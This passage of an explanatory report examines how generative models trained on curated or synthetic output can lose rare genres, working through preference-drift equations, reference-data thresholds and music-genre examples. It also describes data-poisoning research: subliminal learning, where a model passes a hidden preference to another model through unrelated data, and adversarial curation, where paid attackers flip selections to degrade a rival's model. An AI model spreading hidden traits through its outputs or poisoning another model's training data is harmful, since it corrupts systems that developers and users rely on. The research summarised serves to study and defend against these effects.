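A detector's low average error rate can also hide the loss of a rare style. If it wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 human recordings, it would remove 100 from a million. Those losses would hardly matter if they were spread across the catalogue, but if heavy voice processing made one local genre sound artificial, the 100 recordings could be the entire genre.

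Filtering by subject isn't enough either. Xie and Hu describe experiments on subliminal learning in which a model that favoured owls produced data unrelated to owls, and another model trained on that data came to favour owls too. This happened only when both models started from the same base model, so the risk is greater for a company that trains on its own models' output than for one that trains on a competitor's.

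Archives from before generative AI avoid most of these problems. An archive can serve as reference data in every round, so that each new model learns directly from human work, however much synthetic data is also used. Shumailov and colleagues expected such archives to favor companies that had collected web data early, and Schaeffer and colleagues say the leading laboratories already have them.

Using only an archive would have a different drawback, the loss of new human work. Going by Deezer's upload counts, a company that ignored everything released since the start of 2025 would have missed about 60 million human-made tracks by December 2026. It would also miss every genre that emerged in those two years, new slang and new subjects for songs.

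A company could keep the archive and add recent works that pass a filter. It could also choose works by genre instead of at random. If it includes at least 50 shanties in every round, they can't disappear by chance. This protects only genres that somebody has labelled, and the village style with one recording may not have a name.

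## What happens when models and human taste change each other?

Retraining a model on outputs that people have picked, such as their preferred version of a ballad, gives it information about their tastes that unselected output doesn't. If those tastes stay the same, the model's output shifts towards what people like best. If hearing the output changes their tastes, the result can depend on which kind of work was more common at the start.

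### Selection by a fixed taste

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) analyzes what happens when taste never changes. Its real-world example is Midjourney, which returns four pictures per request and lets users enlarge one. The public dataset JourneyDB contains only pictures that users enlarged, so a developer who trains on it is training on people's preferences, even without a reward model.

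In the theory, every song has a fixed reward. The generator makes several songs, a listener picks one according to the Bradley-Terry rule (extended to more than two options), and the next generator reproduces the mix of picked songs exactly. If listeners choose from a very large set, each round multiplies a song's share by $e^{r}$, where *r* is its reward, and then rescales the shares to add up to one. Suppose ballads have a reward of 1.5 and folk songs 0.5, and each makes up half of the output. The ballads' share then rises to 73, 88, 95 and 98 per cent over four rounds. If listeners choose between only two songs, ballads reach 62 per cent after the first round.

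With very large sets, *t* rounds of this give the same result as preference training with a penalty of strength 1/*t* for moving away from the first model. The penalty weakens with each round, so eventually only the most-liked works remain. If people like several kinds of work equally, those kinds keep their original proportions.

The researchers tested this on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, such as aeroplanes, cats and frogs. An image classifier stood in for the users. When it favoured aeroplanes, they took over the generator's output within ten rounds. In a second test, it favoured any picture it could classify with confidence. The classes' shares of the output still became increasingly unequal, because the classifier is more confident about some subjects than others. Listeners who choose songs only for clean production could likewise squeeze out a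 genre they don't dislike.

Real photographs prevented most of this. When they made up two thirds of each round's training data, the classes stayed roughly even, and the classifier's average confidence still rose before levelling off. Ferbach and colleagues also proved a limit on how far the model can move from the reference data, but the proof applies only when the synthetic share is below 1/*K*, where *K* is the number of options people choose from. With four pictures per request, the synthetic share must be less than a quarter.

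### Taste that follows the output

Wei and colleagues let taste change as well. A list of numbers φ(*x*) describes the features of each work *x*, and another list *w* describes the audience's taste. A work's reward is the sum of the products of matching numbers, so it is high when the work has the features people want. Users see *K* works and pick one with probability

$$P(\text{pick } x_k) = \frac{e^{\tau r(x_k)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{\tau r(x_j)}}, \qquad r(x) = w_t \cdot \varphi(x)$$

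The sharpness τ sets how strongly people's choices follow their taste. At zero they pick at random. The next model learns from a mixture of reference data and picked works:

$$p_{t+1}(x) = \eta\,H_t(x)\,p_t(x) + (1-\eta)\,p_{\text{ref}}(x)$$

Here $p_t(x)$ is the share of work *x* in the model's output, η is the synthetic share of the training data, and $H_t(x)$ is the factor by which selection raises or lowers that share. With very many options, $H_t(x)$ is $e^{\tau r(x)}$ divided by its average over the whole output. Finally, taste moves a fraction β of the way towards the average features of the new output:

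$$w_{t+1} = (1-\beta)\,w_t + \beta\,\bar{\varphi}(p_{t+1})$$

Suppose there are only two genres, with no features in common. Ballads make up 60 per cent of the output and folk songs 40 per cent, while taste gives each a weight of 0.5. If taste is fixed, both genres have the same reward, so people pick them in proportion to supply and the split stays at 60 to 40.

If taste now drifts with a β of 0.05, a sharpness of 5 and no reference data, the output doesn't change in the first round, but the weight on ballads rises to 0.95 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.505. In the second round, that slight preference multiplies the odds of ballads by $e^{5 \times 0.01}$, or 1.05, and their share rises to 61 per cent.

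| Round | Ballads in the output | Weight of ballads in taste |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 50% |
| 1 | 60% | 50.5% |
| 2 | 61% | 51% |
| 4 | 67% | 52% |
| 6 | 79% | 55% |
| 8 | 92% | 58% |
| 10 | 98.5% | 62% |

Folk has almost vanished by round 10, although taste has moved only from 50 to 62 per cent. Listeners offered one song of each kind would still choose the folk song 23 per cent of the time. The output changes much faster than taste because every round of selection builds on the last. With slower drift (a β of 0.01), ballads still take over, but they pass 90 per cent in round 17 instead of round 8.

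The larger genre can win even when people start with a slight preference for the smaller one. If taste starts at 51 to 49 in favour of folk, ballads fall to 56 per cent of the output, then recover and take over, but folk wins if taste starts at 52 to 48.

Wei and colleagues proved that when all the training data are synthetic, any single kind of work can take over completely, with taste fully aligned to it. But the proof guarantees that a particular kind will take over only if output and taste start very close to that outcome. In the two-genre example, ballads would already have to exceed 87.5 per cent of the output, with taste strongly in their favour. The theorem doesn't cover the takeover from 60 per cent, which comes from calculating the example round by round.

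### How much reference data is enough?

Reference data pull the output back towards a fixed mix in every round. Suppose the two-genre example uses reference data split evenly between ballads and folk. If ballads slightly outnumber folk songs in the output and taste shifts to match, their lead among the picked songs is 1 + τ/2 times their lead in the output, or 3.5 times at a sharpness τ of 5. Picked songs make up only a share η of the training data, so the lead shrinks if 3.5η is less than 1. An even split is therefore the only stable outcome when this synthetic share is below 29 per cent.

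| Synthetic share | Long-run output |
|---|---|
| 10% | 50–50 from any start |
| 25% | 50–50 from any start |
| 50% | 73–27 |
| 80% | 90–10 |
| 100% | 100–0 |

In the last three rows, the genre that starts ahead gets the larger share. Using half reference data therefore keeps folk from disappearing, but the outcome still depends on the starting point.

Wei and colleagues proved a more general result for any number of kinds of work. The model and taste settle into a single outcome, wherever they start, if

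$$\eta\,(L_p + 2L_w) < 1, \qquad L_p = 2e^{2\tau}(2 + e^{2\tau}), \quad L_w = 2\tau e^{4\tau}$$

The two constants limit how strongly a small change in the output or in taste can affect the next round. They grow extremely fast with the sharpness, τ. At τ = 5, the value the researchers used in their main experiments, the sum in brackets is about 10.7 billion, so the condition allows a synthetic share of about one in ten billion. Their experiment on this point used 10 per cent, about a billion times as much.

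The theorem covers a synthetic share of 10 per cent only if the sharpness is below about 0.15. At that level, someone in the two-genre example who liked only ballads would pick a ballad over a folk song just 54 per cent of the time. The researchers call their range conservative. A system that fails the condition can still be stable, and the 29 per cent threshold suggests that much larger synthetic shares can be safe. But for realistic choices, the evidence for that comes from worked examples and simulations.

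### The image and text experiments

The experiments also used CIFAR-10. In each round, an image generator made 10,000 pictures. A program selected 5,000 of them using the taste list and a classifier's description of each picture, and the researchers trained the generator further on those 5,000. Taste at first favoured only one class and drifted with a β of 0.01.

With no original photographs in the training data, aeroplanes rose from about 10 per cent of the output to more than 95 per cent in 20 rounds. When taste initially favoured cats, cats came to dominate instead. When original photographs made up half of the training data, aeroplanes levelled off at around 50 per cent. When they made up 90 per cent, the classes stayed close to even from both starting points. GPT-2, a small language model, behaved similarly on news articles, with sport passing 90 per cent by round 10 when taste initially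 favoured it.

These runs show that selection can take over a model, but they are weak evidence about drifting taste. The audience wanted only aeroplanes from the start, so fixed taste would have given much the same result. The researchers attribute the differences between runs to the synthetic share, because taste moved slowly. When they raised β to 0.3, aeroplanes took over more slowly, since the varied early output diluted the audience's taste for them. A run that began with balanced taste and unequal output, like the ballad example, would have tested drift much more directly.

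The runs with 90 per cent reference data also ended too early to show taste settling. At a β of 0.01, about 82 per cent of the original taste remained after 20 rounds, so one simulated audience still mostly wanted aeroplanes and the other mostly wanted cats. The outputs for the two audiences were similar because both runs used the same reference data.

The equations also overestimate the speed of change. With these settings, they predict that aeroplanes would go from 10 to 94 per cent in a single round. One likely reason is that the researchers trained the generator only briefly each time, while the equations assume that it learns the new mix perfectly. Ten rounds in a calculation therefore don't correspond to ten releases of a real generator.

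### Choosing which human work to add

A company has to pay for reference data, and rare kinds of work usually cost more to find. Wei and colleagues designed a method to find the cheapest mix of data that protects chosen kinds of work. In their image test, frogs, horses, ships and trucks each had to stay above 8 per cent of the output. Pictures of these four cost 25 to 30 units each, pictures of aeroplanes and cars cost 1, and the rest cost 11 to 16.

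The method assumes the worst case, in which users never pick a frog, so reference pictures of frogs alone must make up 8 per cent of all training data. If reference data are a third of the total, frogs must be about 24 per cent of the reference data. For each possible synthetic share, a standard optimisation program finds the cheapest mix that meets all four targets, and the company picks the cheapest of these mixes.

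| Reference data | Share of training data | Cost per round | Lowest protected class after 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even mix of ten classes | 50% | 41,000 | 5.9% |
| Even mix of ten classes | 80% | 65,600 | 9.7% |
| Designed mix | 33% | 44,043 | 8.4% |

The designed mix cost a third less than the even mix that met the target. That figure somewhat overstates the saving, because the researchers didn't report an even mix between 50 and 80 per cent. If the result for the lowest class rises steadily between those two points, an even mix would meet the target at about 67 per cent, for roughly 55,000 units, and the saving would be closer to a fifth.

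This protection doesn't depend on the theorem about a single stable outcome. If the model learns its training mix accurately, the reference frogs set a minimum in every round, whatever users pick. GPT-2 did not learn its mix accurately. The researchers wanted world news to stay above 15 per cent of its output. Because GPT-2 had produced only about 37.5 per cent of the predicted share, they aimed for 40 per cent in the calculation. World news still reached only 14 per cent, and the designed mix cost a third more than an even one that reached 12 per cent.

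The savings also come from dropping classes that nobody has asked to protect. The designed image mix contains no birds, cats, deer or dogs. According to the equations, at this synthetic share a class shrinks by at least a third each round if it gets no reference data and is less popular than average. A music company using the method would have to list sea shanties as protected in advance, or it might save money by dropping them.

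### Two groups that disagree

So far, everyone in the audience has shared a single taste. In *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, Falahati, Amiri and colleagues (2026) proved that two conflicting tastes can keep a model's output varied without new human work. Each selection follows the first group's preference with probability *q* and the second group's otherwise. If folk fans make 40 per cent of the selections and the two groups disagree strongly enough, folk settles at about 40 per cent of the output.

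In the simplest case, this split also matches the Nash bargaining solution, a standard method in economics for dividing gains between parties. But each group is weighted by its share of the selections, so a group that clicks twice as often counts twice as much.

The proof assumes that the two groups' favourite works do not overlap and that the first model already produces some of both. Each group must like the other's favourites clearly less than its own. All other works must lose share in every round, which rules out a popular compromise such as a folk ballad that both groups quite like. The main results also assume that people choose from very large sets and that the model learns the selected mix perfectly.

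When there are only two genres and both groups' preferences are equally strong, the equations give an exact threshold. A minority that makes a share *q* of the selections keeps its genre only if it favours that genre by odds of more than (1 − *q*)/*q*. For example, if folk fans make a fifth of the selections, they have to choose folk over ballads more than 80 per cent of the time to keep their genre.

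In the image experiments, minority preferences had less influence than the theory suggests. Falahati and colleagues measured variety by entropy, which is 0 when all pictures belong to one class and 2.3 when ten classes are equally common. Two preferences with equal weight gave 1.10. When the weaker preference decided 30 per cent of selections or fewer, entropy was never above 0.11, although a 30 to 70 split between two classes would have given 0.61. Adding more preferences raised entropy, and five equal ones gave 1.69. But each preference was for one class of picture, so it is not surprising that about five classes survived.

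In this theory, both groups' tastes are fixed. If each group instead drifts towards the average of the same output, as in Wei's equations, the gap between them shrinks by a fraction β every round. If β is 0.05, the gap halves in about 14 rounds. Eventually the groups share one taste, the conditions of the proof no longer hold, and any lead one genre has can grow as it did in the ballad example. Falahati and colleagues saw a similar loss in simulations with fixed tastes when they placed the two preferences closer together, and the model settled on a compromise between them.

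Disagreement between groups can therefore protect variety only while something keeps their tastes apart. Separate playlists might do this, since folk fans who mostly hear folk have less reason to drift towards ballads. Wei and colleagues give equations for several groups that share one model, but leave open whether the groups' tastes converge.

### Selections that aren't honest

Some selections may come from people who want to damage a model. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, Wei and Zhang (2025) imagine a company that pays people to pick unpopular outputs on a rival's service. In their theory, the rival's model keeps improving for real users if the malicious choices tend to agree with those users' preferences, but it can get worse if they tend to disagree.

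In the test, simulated users ranked the ten CIFAR-10 classes from aeroplanes, which they liked best, to trucks, which they liked least. The attackers reversed 20 per cent of the recorded preferences, choosing the ones that would do the most harm. The generator came to produce mostly horses, ships and trucks. Reversing the same number at random did less damage, and its effects varied from run to run.

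Adding real photographs moved the output back towards the photographs' mix of classes, but not towards what the users wanted. Wei and Zhang conclude that real data don't defend against the attack. The photographs do limit its effect, though, because a model that produces every class evenly still serves these users better than one that produces mostly trucks. The attackers were also well informed, since they could learn real users' preferences from their own service and knew what share of their changes would get through.

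Streaming fraud could have a similar effect even if nobody intends to harm a model. Suppose a generator trains only on selected songs, real listeners favour folk over ballads by 7 to 3, and bots always pick ballads. Without bots, ballads would disappear from the output. If bots make a fifth of all selections, ballads settle at 35 per cent of the output. If bots make more than four sevenths (57 per cent) of selections, folk disappears instead. In the earlier example of fake plays, bots made 170 of the 270 plays, or 63 per cent, which is above that threshold.

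### Boredom, rebellion and other music

None of these experiments had human participants. Wei's model represents the audience as a list of numbers that always moves towards the average output, regardless of whether the audience likes that output. The researchers also discuss versions in which taste responds less strongly to a large gap, or at a speed that depends on the situation, but taste still moves in the same direction.

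Earlier models of recommendation software, such as the one in Sarah Dean and Jamie Morgenstern's *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (2022), assume instead that people move towards content they enjoy and away from content they dislike. In models of this kind, playing everyone the same ballads can make ballad fans keener and drive folk fans further away, so the audience splits into two camps instead of converging. That would preserve the disagreement that Falahati's result depends on. As Wei and colleagues point out, the recommendation software in Dean and Morgenstern's model picks from a fixed catalogue, so changes in taste don't affect what gets made.

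Boredom would change the outcome more. If people drifted away from whatever they heard most, ballads would lose their appeal as they became common. In the two-genre example, the genres would then take turns in the lead and settle towards an even split, even without reference data. Experiments with people have not established whether lasting exposure to AI-generated work changes taste, or in which direction.

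The model also assumes that people hear nothing except the generator's output. Suppose only a fraction *s* of their listening comes from the generator and the rest is evenly divided between ballads and folk. With evenly split reference data, the largest synthetic share that still guarantees an even outcome becomes

$$\eta = \frac{1}{1 + s\tau/2}$$

At a sharpness of 5, this is 29 per cent when everything people hear comes from the generator, 44 per cent when half does, and about 99 per cent when 0.45 per cent does, the top of the range estimated from Deezer's data. At 0.45 per cent, drifting taste would matter only for a company that trained almost entirely on selected AI output. Selection by fixed tastes doesn't depend on how much people listen, so a generator trained mainly on people's picks could narrow long before anyone's taste had changed.
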